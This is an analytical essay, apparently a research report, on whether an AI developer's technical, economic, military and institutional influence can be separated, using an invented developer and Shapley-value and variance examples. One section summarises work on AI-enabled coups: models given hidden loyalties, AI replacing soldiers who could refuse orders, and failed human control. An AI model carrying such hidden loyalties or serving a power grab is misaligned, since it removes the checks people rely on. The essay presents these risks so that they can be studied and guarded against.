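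The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI companies' market power and political power reinforce each other. It observes that the leading group had hardly changed in two years. Three of its members were large technology companies (Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three were newer developers: Anthropic, which had money from Google and Amazon, OpenAI, which had money from Microsoft, and Musk's xAI. Some of the money invested in Anthropic and OpenAI returned to the investors as payments for cloud services. In the institute's account, large companies use talk of an arms race with China to obtain tax exemptions for data centres. They also seek subsidies and steady public contracts, often from police forces or the military, to reduce their financial risk. This support helps them stay dominant. The institute writes of "embedding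 corporate interests into state apparatuses and vice versa".

Robert Dahl's 1958 reply to Mills applies here too. He argued that anyone who claims that an elite rules should identify its members in advance, find important decisions on which their preferences conflict with other people's, and show that the elite regularly wins. Shared schools and overlapping careers show that a group could act together, but not that it did or that it prevailed.

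By this test, the institute's own report contains evidence against its argument. The US Justice Department proved in court that Google had illegal monopolies in search and advertising, and asked for remedies that included selling its Chrome browser. Google lost even though few companies had more money or infrastructure. This is only one case, and a court can find against a company without imposing a remedy that changes much. The case also showed a less visible kind of power. The institute says that the head of Perplexity, a smaller AI company that depended on Google, expressed interest in buying Chrome and then took care not to annoy Google. Dahl's test would miss this influence unless someone knew what Perplexity's head would otherwise have said. The institute also calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", which fits poorly with the idea of a closed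 circle that can always repair its losses.

The definitions also still apply when one person or organisation controls several sources, as they did for Mann's "promiscuous" organisations. If Tarn's founder also held a government post, a president could dismiss him from it, but he would still own his shares.

The greater difficulty is in measuring each source's contribution. Suppose every developer with a leading model also has senior officials' attention, because the same investors and executives arrange both. An analyst could not then compare a developer that has only the model with one that has only the attention. Even if the two sources had quite different effects, records of past decisions would not show which effect came from which source.

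### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason for entanglement that does not depend on an elite. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI improves, even if nobody plans a takeover. These systems serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, and partly because the systems depend on people to function. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. States depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, which they may never have noticed they had.

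Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links that let the three systems check each other can also spread harm from one system to another. A government can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain a government, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar reason to seek favourable laws, and those laws would bring them more money to spend on politics.

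Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one system can weaken people's position in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI profits to support everyone who has lost a wage. People would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The researchers compare this with countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments have less need to bargain with their citizens. The policy would restore people's economic position but weaken their political one.

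Something similar could happen to a government that tries to limit a developer. A heavy tax on Tarn's profits would reduce the economic source of Tarn's influence. But if the tax came to fund a large part of the public budget, the finance ministry would have a reason to protect those profits, and ministers might listen to Tarn more than before.

As an argument against separating the sources, this has two weaknesses. First, the paper describes the direction of the links between systems but doesn't estimate their strength, so a reader can't tell whether a change in one system would grow or fade as it spread. Second, Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on defining the systems separately. They explain how each one could fail independently before they connect them, and they propose different measures for each, such as AI's share of GDP for the economy and the proportion of popular content that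 humans create for culture. They also ask researchers to track how changes in one domain affect the others, which would be impossible if nobody could tell the domains apart.

A historical example they take from another writer, Millidge, also suggests that advantages don't always renew themselves. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Millidge uses the case to argue that owning capital doesn't reliably protect people while technology changes quickly. The case is equally a reason to doubt that a developer with leads in several sources of influence will keep using each to gain more of the others, since a new technology can reduce the value of what the leader already owns.

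### A line that the law drew

The Marxist historian Ellen Meiksins Wood made a more basic objection in *The Separation of the Economic and the Political in Capitalism* (1981). A feudal lord could take part of a peasant's harvest because he had armed men, a court and legal rights over the peasant. His economic and political power were largely the same thing. A capitalist employer doesn't need his own soldiers or court, because people without land have to work for wages, and the state protects the employer's property and enforces contracts.

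Wood accepted that capitalism separates economic from political power in this way, but she argued that the separation is a feature of one kind of society and that it conceals the political power of employers. An employer's authority to decide what workers do all day is political power that property law has placed in private hands, and people who treat "the economy" as a separate sphere are inclined to overlook it.

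For AI developers, this means that the economic and technical sources partly consist of the institutional one. Tarn's computing cluster is worth billions only because courts and police would stop other people from using it, and Tarn's revenue depends on contracts that a judge would enforce. Legal rights belong under the institutional heading, and without them Tarn would have no wealth. An analyst therefore cannot remove those rights and leave Tarn's wealth unchanged. This argument does not depend on one source being converted into another, because Tarn never had wealth without legal rights.

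The best reply is probably that every developer in a country has roughly the same basic legal rights, so those rights can't explain why one has more influence than another. An investigator who says that a dropped match caused a fire knows that the fire also needed oxygen, but the buildings that didn't burn had oxygen too. An analyst can likewise take property and contract law as given and ask what happens when a developer loses revenue or gains an official role.

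This works only while the law stays the same. If a government claimed the right to use Tarn's model however it liked, or took over its computing cluster, Tarn's legal rights and its wealth would change together. Any claim that the sources are separable should therefore state which legal order it assumes. Such claims are least reliable in a national emergency, when a government may be willing to change the rules and the influence of AI developers might matter most.

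Another possible reply to Wood is that medieval Europe, as Mann describes it, had independent merchants and artisans, which suggests that some separation is older than she allowed. But most people then were peasants, and her account of lords still fits them. In *Historical Materialism, Historical Sociology*, a review of Mann's first volume, Wickham (1988) urges caution in using that volume against Marx, because it stops at 1760 and Marx was not particularly concerned with the world before capitalism.

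### Replacing the people who can refuse

All the writers discussed so far describe societies in which anyone who wants power needs other people's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. Someone who seizes a country today needs soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will keep the government running afterwards. Coup leaders have to worry that many of them may refuse. If AI systems could fight, plan and administer, whoever controlled those systems could do without most of these people.

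Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone at a developer could build secret loyalties into its models, which might then spread to the military and government systems that use them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy or break into computer systems. The threat could come from heads of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company.

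Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about governments. A government has to avoid antagonising its police and army too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Both restraints weaken as machines take over the work of police and soldiers.

The argument matters for separability because a developer now needs human cooperation to turn technical capability into the other sources of influence. Tarn may have the best military planning model, but it has no army. To gain military influence, it has to persuade a ministry to buy the model, commanders to trust it and soldiers to act on its advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan to seize power with Tarn's models needs the cooperation of five groups, each with an independent 50% chance of agreeing. The plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI can replace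 three of the groups, only two can refuse, and the chance rises to 25% even though nobody has become more willing to help. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but replacing groups with AI would still leave fewer people able to refuse.

This is a forecast about capable and reliable AI, and it depends on several conditions. Somebody has to build the autonomous weapons and deploy them in large numbers, which takes money, factories and, usually, a government's permission. Developers would therefore need human cooperation at first, even if they could later manage without it. The AI systems would also have to obey. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems wouldn't challenge authority as human officials do, provided that people successfully control them, but that control may fail. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the lost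 restraint. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind, along with auditing systems for secret loyalties and giving more than one institution access to powerful systems.

Even if the forecast is right, technical capability and military command would remain different, because a company could have an excellent model and no weapons for it to control. But going from technical capability to military command would take less time and persuasion.

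### Weak links and short periods

The most general reply to all these arguments depends on timescale and comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he pointed out that the parts of many systems affect each other, but much more slowly or weakly than the things inside each part do. He called such systems nearly decomposable. His example was a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside them. If the temperature varies from place to place in the morning, each room soon reaches a roughly even temperature, but the rooms may still differ from one another that evening. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Someone predicting a room's temperature an hour from now can mostly ignore the other rooms.

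In 1961, Simon and the economist Albert Ando showed mathematically that when the links between parts of a system are weak enough, each part behaves for a while almost as if it were alone. Over longer periods the parts affect one another, but an analyst can summarise each by a few totals without tracking its internal details.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the strength of the links. Let *a* be Tarn's economic source and *b* its institutional source, both measured as the difference from their usual levels. At each step, each source keeps 0.9 of its value, and an amount equal to a fraction *e* of that value is added to the other:

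a(next) = 0.9a + eb

b(next) = 0.9b + ea

Tarn then receives a windfall that raises *a* by 100 and leaves *b* at zero. The sum of the two sources is multiplied by 0.9 + e at every step, and the difference between them by 0.9 − e, which gives these values:

| Steps after the windfall | Weak link, e = 0.01 | Strong link, e = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 and 1 | 90 and 9 |
| 10 | 35 and 4 | 51 and 39 |
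| 50 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 30 and 30 |

With no link, the economic source would stand at about 35 after ten steps, the same rounded figure as with the weak link. With the weak link, an analyst could therefore study only Tarn's money over those ten steps, ignore its official roles, and make almost no error. With the strong link, the same analyst would predict 35 for the economic source when the actual figure was 51, and would miss the 39 that had appeared in the institutional source. The weakly linked sources eventually move closer together, but by then almost none of the windfall remains.

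If *e* is above 0.1, the total grows at every step. This would be the extreme form of the loop that the AI Now Institute describes, in which money brings political support worth more than it cost. Nobody appears to have estimated *e* for a real developer, or how long a step would last. Buying computing power might take a few weeks, and cultivating officials in the patient way Bourdieu described might take several years. The links are also unlikely to be equally strong in both directions.

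The same figures apply to losses. If a government removed 100 from Tarn's economic source, a strong link would spread the damage to its institutional source and slow the recovery of both. But the equations don't allow Tarn to react. A company whose revenue falls may use all the institutional influence it has to get the limit lifted, and a strong link would then help it. The spread of losses is therefore compatible with the worry that conversion lets a developer escape a limit.

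Simon's reply also assumes that the links keep the same strength, but the argument about coups is that AI would strengthen those links. Suppose *e* is 0.01 for the first five steps after the windfall and 0.09 for the next five. At the tenth step, the two sources are at about 39 and 20. A regulator who measured the link during the first five steps and found it safely weak would have predicted 35 and 4.

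## Methods for calculating each source's share

When sources are only weakly linked, an analyst can study one for a while and ignore the others, but this doesn't show how much of a developer's influence each source accounts for. Several methods calculate these shares. They give different results from the same facts when sources produce more influence together than they would separately.

A larger invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 public offices have adopted Tarn's preferred test for new models, and that none would have done so if Tarn had lacked all four of its sources: technical (T), economic (E), military (M) and institutional (I). Tarn's influence here is therefore 100 offices. Its leading model alone would have persuaded 20 offices, its money alone 10, and its seat on the advisory body alone 5. The army's reliance on Tarn would have persuaded no civilian office by itself.

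Some combinations win additional offices:

| Combination | Additional offices | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| T + E | 30 | Tarn can pay engineers to set up its model and test in each office |
| T + M | 10 | The army's experience is evidence that the model works |
| E + I | 10 | Tarn can fund studies for the advisory body to discuss |
| T + M + I | 15 | Tarn's adviser can tell other officials about the army's results |

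The sources acting alone account for 35 offices, and the combinations for the other 65.

### Three ways to credit a source

The simplest method credits each source with the effect it would have on its own. The technical source gets 20 offices, the economic 10, the military 0 and the institutional 5. These figures show what Tarn could do with only one source, but they leave 65 offices unassigned.

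An analyst can instead remove one source and count the offices lost. Without its model, Tarn would lose the 20 offices that the model wins alone, plus the 30, 10 and 15 from the combinations that include it, a total of 75. The same calculation gives 50 for the economic source, 25 for the military and 30 for the institutional. A regulator considering a single limit needs these figures. They add up to 180, however, because offices won by two sources together count twice and those won by three count three times. If a regulator removed both the model and the money, Tarn would lose 95 offices, not the 125 that adding the two figures gives.

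The *Shapley value*, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a compromise between these two. It is calculated by adding Tarn's sources one at a time and crediting each with the offices it adds. In the order T, E, M, I, the model adds 20, the money 40, the army's reliance 10 and the advisory seat 30. In the order I, M, E, T, the seat adds 5, the army's reliance adds nothing, the money adds 20 and the model adds 75. There are 24 possible orders, and a source's Shapley value is the average number of offices it adds across all of them.

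| Source | Alone | Loss when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 20 | 75 | 45 |
| Economic | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Military | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Institutional | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Sum | 35 | 180 | 100 |

The formula for source *i* is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of sources, S is a set of sources that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of sources in S, and v is the number of offices that a set wins. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to S. The sum covers every possible S.

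There are eight such sets for the military source. The military source adds 10 offices when it joins the model alone, 10 when it joins the model and money, 25 when it joins the model and seat, and 25 when it joins all three. It adds nothing to the other four sets. The weight is 1/12 for a set of one or two sources and 1/4 for the set of three, so its Shapley value is (10 + 10 + 25)/12 + 25/4 = 10.

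Shapley did not choose this average because it looked reasonable. As *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) recounts, four axioms define a fair split, and he proved that only one method satisfies them all. In plain words, they are:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two sources that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- A source that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
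- If an analyst divides two outcomes separately and adds up each source's shares, the result is the same as if the analyst had divided the two outcomes together.

### A convention for dividing the interaction

The Shapley value splits the offices due to each combination of sources equally among the sources in it. The model's share is therefore 45 of the 100 offices: the 20 due to the model alone, half of the 30 due to the model and the money together, half of the 10 due to the model and the army's reliance together, and a third of the 15 that need three sources. The shares always add up to 100, which makes the sources look separable in amount even though 65 of the offices are due to interaction.

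Nothing about the offices requires an equal split, so an analyst could instead divide each combination's offices in proportion to what its members win alone. The technical source would then get 62, the economic about 27, the military 0 and the institutional about 11. These shares also add up to 100, and the rule satisfies the first three axioms. It breaks only the fourth, which requires, for example, that the shares for the north and south of a country add up to the shares for the whole country. That property is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the army's reliance is responsible for ten offices rather than none.

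The Shapley value also gives equal weight to every order in which a developer could acquire its sources of influence, including orders that are very unlikely. For example, an army would not come to rely on Tarn before Tarn had a model. If Tarn acquired its model, money, advisory seat and army contract in that order, the contract added 25 offices rather than 10.

The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the sources. If the analyst splits the technical source into chips and know-how, each useless without the other, the two together get about 54 offices, up from 45 for the single source. Nothing about Tarn has changed, but the technical source now counts as two members of every combination instead of one. Social theorists disagree about whether to split economic power and whether technology is a source at all, so this dependence on the list is a serious weakness here.

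An analyst must also decide what it means for a source to be absent. Without its economic source, Tarn could be bankrupt, or it could have the revenue of an average software company. The same problem arises when Shapley values are used to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms for doing this and explains that different ways of removing an input produce different types of Shapley value.

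The arithmetic is easy with four sources, but the formula needs the number of offices for all 16 combinations, including the one with no sources. An analyst can observe only the case in which Tarn has all four, and has to estimate the other 15 from similar companies, experiments or judgement. Some of those combinations may be impossible, since a company with no money could not keep a leading model running for long.

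### Shares of variance

One way to avoid imagining the missing combinations is to compare many developers that differ in their sources of influence. A standard statistical tool for this is the *analysis of variance*, which measures how much an outcome varies across a population and assigns parts of the variation to different factors. Geneticists have used it to estimate how much of the variation in a trait such as height is associated with genes and how much with environment.

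The best-known criticism of this practice is the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, republished 2006). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick is absurd. Lewontin thought that dividing a man's height between his genes and his environment was absurd in the same way. He argued that geneticists had avoided this problem by asking instead how far people differ from the average, and had then treated the answer as if it were about causes.

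The answer to that other question depends on which developers are in the population. Suppose 100 developers differ only in whether they have a leading model and whether they have ample money. As in Tarn's example, the model alone yields 20 offices, the money alone yields 10, and both together yield 60.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with both | 45 | 45 |
| With money only | 45 | 5 |
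| With a model only | 5 | 45 |
| With neither | 5 | 5 |
| Variance due to the model | 88% | 23% |
| Variance due to money | 9% | 72% |
| Variance due to interaction | 3% | 4% |

Models and money have the same effects in both populations. Money appears unimportant in population A because nearly every developer there has it. The interaction looks negligible in both populations, although a developer with both sources wins 60 offices, half of which depend on the combination. Lewontin also warned that a small interaction in an analysis of variance is poor evidence that the causes act independently, because the analysis covers only a narrow range of circumstances.

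He also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total. Suppose only 10 developers in 100 have a leading model, and half of those with a model and half of those without have ample money. The variance is then 173. If somebody publishes a leading model that anyone can use, developers no longer differ in their models, but the variance rises to 400 because money, which used to be worth 10 offices to most developers, is now worth 40 to all of them.

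Lewontin allowed an exception for causes that simply add up, so that a model brings the same number of offices whatever else a developer has. The analysis can then recover each cause's effect from any population. He objected to assuming that causes add up just because it is simpler. When he plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, many of the lines for different genetic types crossed, so the type that did best at one temperature did worse at another. He wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, which is the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. For Tarn, this would be the list of outcomes for all 16 combinations.

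Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors. Finding that a trait differs between plant varieties, for instance, doesn't identify the genes responsible. This objection adds to the problem more than it answers Lewontin. Even if a survey showed that most of the variation in offices won was associated with which company was asking, an analyst would still have to find out whether the companies' models, money or connections mattered.

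### When a division makes sense

Some joint effects can be divided cleanly among their causes. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and neither force depends on the presence of the other. Together they make up the total force. Nobody has a comparable law for calculating how much influence a billion dollars gives an AI developer independently of its other resources.

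The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, accepts Lewontin's criticism of the analysis of variance but thinks that analysts can still measure the strength of a cause, even in a single case. He defines it as:

strength = outcome(C1 and W) − outcome(C0 and W)

C1 is the actual level of the cause, C0 is a comparison level, and W is everything else, which stays the same. This is close to Dahl's measure of power. The effect of a source alone and the loss when it is removed both fit the formula. W contains none of Tarn's other sources in the first case and all of them in the second, so neither result is the true strength of the source.

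The choice of C0 matters just as much. In Northcott's hypothetical example, a farmer can improve either the fertiliser or the breed of his plants. A better mix of fertilisers raises their average height by 7.5 units, while a modest change of breeds raises it by 2.5. But a smaller improvement in fertiliser raises it by only 3, and switching entirely to the best breed raises it by 5. Which is the stronger cause depends on the changes the farmer is comparing, but an analysis of variance gives only a single ranking, with fertiliser first.

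Northcott uses this to explain why dividing a plant's height between genes and environment seems absurd. People imagine a plant with no genes, or one with no environment. Either plant would have a height of zero, so each cause is responsible for the whole height. Comparing two actual breeds and two actual fertilisers would give more useful answers.

A government can use the same approach with a developer. It may need to know whether a 20% tax on Tarn's profits would reduce Tarn's influence more than removing Tarn from the advisory body. This question has an answer even when the sources interact, and answering it doesn't require knowing what percentage of the influence is economic. Northcott's *Partial explanations in social science* (2012) also treats questions such as how much of a rise in murders was due to unemployment as questions about the size of each cause's contribution. In his approach,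 the strengths needn't add up to anything, so they can't support a claim that the sources are separable in amount.

### Sources that carry the same information

Sources can also overlap, as a leading model and senior officials' attention do if every developer has both or neither. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, tries to distinguish overlap from interaction. It starts with the amount by which knowing about the sources reduces uncertainty about an outcome. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For two sources, the method divides the information into four parts:

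- **Unique to the first source:** only that source provides it.
- **Unique to the second source:** only that source provides it.
- **Redundant:** either source provides it.
- **Joint:** only the two together provide it.

Suppose that a ministry adopts a developer's test only if the developer has both a leading model and an advisory seat. Half of all developers have a model, half have a seat, and having one makes the other no more likely. Knowing about both settles what the ministry will do and is worth 0.81 bits. Knowing about only one is worth 0.31 bits. This gives three equations:

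unique(model) + redundant = 0.31

unique(seat) + redundant = 0.31

unique(model) + unique(seat) + redundant + joint = 0.81

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the analyst also needs a definition of redundancy. Researchers have proposed several, which give different results. The joint part is 0.19 bits if the redundant part is zero, and 0.50 bits if the redundant part is 0.31 bits. As with the Shapley value, the analyst has to choose a convention because the facts alone don't determine the answer.

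The method also needs far more data than anyone has about AI developers. The number of parts rises from 4 with two sources to 166 with four. To estimate even the simpler quantities, an analyst would need records of many decisions for each of the 16 combinations of sources, including decisions involving developers with an army contract and no money. Only a few companies train leading models, and nearly all of them are rich. Even with enough data, the method would measure prediction rather than influence. The vote of Dahl's chameleon senator, who guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way, would predict the result well without affecting it.

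### When logarithms help

If sources multiply each other's effects, an analyst can use logarithms to turn the product into a sum. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get that number, so it is 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms, meaning improvements in how developers design and train models, improved language models about as much as 22,000 times more computation would have. Over the same period, developers increased the computation they used about a million-fold. Together, these give a 22-billion-fold increase in what the paper calls effective compute. In base-10 logarithms, algorithms contribute 4.3 and computing power 6, for a total of 10.3, so computing power's share is 58% and algorithms' share is 42%, whichever came first.

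Using logarithms divides up the ratio by which influence grew, but an interaction remains when influence is counted in offices. Suppose a developer influences 10 offices, and either a better model or a bigger budget would double that number. With both, it would influence 40. Logarithms give each improvement half of the credit. But each improvement alone adds 10 offices and the two together add 30, so 10 of the 30 are due to the combination. Logarithms are appropriate for measuring how many times influence has grown, but they don't help a regulator who wants to know how many offices would change their decisions.

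Shares based on logarithms can't be calculated if a source starts at zero, because zero has no logarithm. Suppose that influence is the product of a model score, which rises from 1 to 10, and a defence-contract score, which rises from 0 to 10. An analyst might replace the zero with a small number, but the shares then depend on the number chosen. With 0.1, the contract score grows by two factors of ten and the model score by one, so the contracts get 67% of the credit. With 0.001, the contract score grows by four factors of ten, and the contracts get 80%.

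Another reason logarithms wouldn't help with Tarn's 100 offices is that one missing source makes a product zero, but Tarn wins 20 offices with its model alone.

### Computing power and algorithms

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that dividing effective compute into 58% and 42% gives only a rough picture. They call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large, so they also used Shapley values.

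Their data covered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. They fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its size and its training data increase:

error = A / (effective size)^a + B / (effective data)^b

Effective size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate every year. Effective data is calculated the same way. The yearly factors represent improvements in both algorithms and data quality, which the equation can't separate. Ho and colleagues used the fitted equation to estimate results for combinations that never existed, such as a model of GPT-3's size built with the algorithms of 2012. They then calculated Shapley values for size, data and the two yearly factors. The table combines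 size and data under computing power, and the two yearly factors under algorithms.

| Comparison | Computing power | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

An LSTM is an older type of language model that the transformer replaced. Across all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to computing power and 5–40% to algorithms.

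These shares assume that an algorithmic improvement multiplies the value of computation by the same amount for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models. In one set of experiments, they took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, usually one at a time. This is the loss-when-removed method, and it overcounts here as it did with Tarn. Multiplying the separate gains for every change since the LSTM implies that the modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the actual figure was 7.9. They compare using an older component in a modern transformer to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original because the other parts don't fit it. Using logarithms doesn't correct the overcount,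 because the gains don't multiply.

Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Their trend lines, extended to 2023 computing budgets, imply that switching from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against training data, which also matters more at large scale, was worth 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale were worth about 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives roughly 3,400, which agrees with their total of 3,360 after rounding. In logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total.

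That total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, but it doesn't refute the larger figure. Gundlach and colleagues' trend lines come from very small models. When they changed the gap between the two lines' slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the results at a small measured scale fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two estimates also cover slightly different periods, with Ho and colleagues' running from 2014 to 2023 and Gundlach and colleagues' starting in 2012.

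The two papers disagree more sharply about the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 46), which is about 20% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They also write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer, but that figure appears to be a 61-fold gain in machine translation that Ho and colleagues cite from earlier work.

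If Gundlach and colleagues are right that an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, the amount algorithms contribute cannot be separated from the amount computing power contributes. Suppose, in rounded figures, that a new algorithm improves a small model as much as 8 times more computation would, and a large model as much as 350 times more would, while developers increase computation a million-fold. The combined gain is 8.5 in base-10 logarithms. The algorithm contributes 0.9 of this if it arrives before the additional computation and 2.5 if it arrives afterwards, so its share is either 11% or 30%. The Shapley value averages the two and gives 20%. Ho and colleagues' shares may still summarize the past fairly, but some of the progress they credit to algorithms would then come from the interaction between algorithms and computing power.

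Their data could not show whether the benefits of scale changed over time, because versions of the equation that allowed for such changes predicted the results about as well as the version they chose. They also warned that the gains from an innovation might depend on scale, and that developers had improved algorithms and increased computation at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The effects of AI developers' money and official access are hard to separate for the same reason.

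The rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison, as Northcott would expect. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model to process each piece of text. The algorithmic advantage of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary transformers.

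Neither paper covers the reinforcement learning and reasoning methods that have since become central to training, so their percentages describe an earlier period. The dependence on scale still matters to anyone who wants to limit the technical source of a developer's influence. If Tarn had used its algorithms with far less computing power, it would also have lost much of their benefit. A cap on its chips could therefore reduce its progress by more than the share that a Shapley calculation credits to computing power.

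## Frameworks and indices for comparing AI developers

A Shapley calculation requires an estimate of what a developer would achieve with every combination of its sources. Researchers who write about AI and power have mostly used easier methods, either sorting examples under a list of kinds of power or proposing a score for each kind. Sorting tests whether the sources can be defined separately, because each example should fit under only one. Combining the scores raises the further question of how much each source contributes.

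### Sorting what states and companies do to each other

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) distinguishes four ways governments and AI companies affect each other's power. A state can reinforce or undermine a company's power, and a company can reinforce or undermine a state's. For each relation, the paper lists political mechanisms (regulation, propaganda and geopolitical strategy), economic mechanisms (trade policy, financial rules and the allocation of resources) and technical mechanisms (control over infrastructure, computing power and innovation).

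This gives a grid of twelve boxes. For example, a government that gives its own developers priority access to chips belongs in the technical box for states that reinforce companies.

They use DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of a company that reinforces a state. Hundreds of products and government services in China use its models, including surveillance systems that collect biometric data, monitor social media and report to the security services and the military. The company also censors answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan, as Chinese rules require.

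The case shows why it is hard to classify a company's actions by whose power they increase. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that a company's help with surveillance may strengthen a state at first and later leave it dependent on the technology. The same act would then strengthen the state and give the company a source of influence over it. A state's dependence on DeepSeek may be weak, since the company publishes models that others can run without its help.

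Singh and Reuel begin their paper by saying that large technology companies have political, economic, military and technological power, but their grid has no military column, and they put autonomous weapons and cyber tools under political mechanisms. If Tarn, the invented developer, lost its army contract and gained a second advisory seat, both changes would fall in the political column, and an analyst might conclude that little had changed.

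Some items also appear in more than one column:

- Surveillance is political in the general grid and economic in the summary of the DeepSeek case.
- A company that moves abroad to escape regulation uses a political mechanism, while one that only threatens to move uses an economic one.
- In the American case, private investment in AI infrastructure is economic and the construction of Stargate is technical. Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, so it is an example of the private investment.

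These overlaps do little harm in a grid used as a checklist. A data centre is both an investment and a supply of computing power. The overlaps would do more harm if someone counted the items in each column to judge which kind of power was greatest. Singh and Reuel don't do this, and they name the lack of quantitative measures as a limitation.

### Kinds of power that feed each other

*The Digital Gorilla*, which treats some AI systems as actors alongside people, states and enterprises, divides power into five kinds:

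- **Economic:** the ability to allocate or withhold money, labour and other resources.
- **Epistemic:** control over data and information systems, and so over what people accept as fact.
- **Narrative:** the ability to shape how people interpret those facts.
- **Authoritative:** the ability to command because others accept the command as legitimate.
- **Physical:** the ability to use force, or to control movement and access to places.

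The paper's category of narrative power covers influence such as a chatbot making its users slightly more likely to accept an election result. This influence does not fit clearly under the technical, economic, military or institutional sources of a developer's influence. The paper has no separate category for technology because it treats technical capability as part of what makes an AI system an actor.

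The paper treats military power as physical, listing armies under the physical power of the state. For enterprises, the same heading covers industrial assets, physical infrastructure and logistics. An army's reliance on a company's software doesn't clearly belong in either place. The police appear under both the authoritative and the physical power of the state, which makes sense because people obey them partly out of respect for the law and partly out of fear of arrest.

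The paper's main claim about how the five kinds of power are connected is that epistemic power leads to other kinds. An actor with better data gains economically through market intelligence. It gains authority when it helps set the agenda or select the evidence for a policy, and physical capability when its data feed into targeting systems. The paper therefore calls epistemic power "an upstream modality".

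If this is right, adding up scores for the five kinds could count the same influence more than once. Suppose Tarn's forecasts persuade a ministry to drop a rule. One analyst might credit this to epistemic power, because the ministry believed the forecasts, and another to authoritative power, because Tarn helped decide which evidence the ministry considered. Only one decision has changed, so an index that raised both scores would overstate the effect. But if the same forecasts also helped Tarn win customers, that effect should count separately. *Spillover* could mean either one effect that fits two categories or two separate effects, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of each there is.

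A different starting point comes from Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, where money is upstream. His subject is the whole AI economy, which he describes as a chain:

finance → infrastructure → capability → productivity

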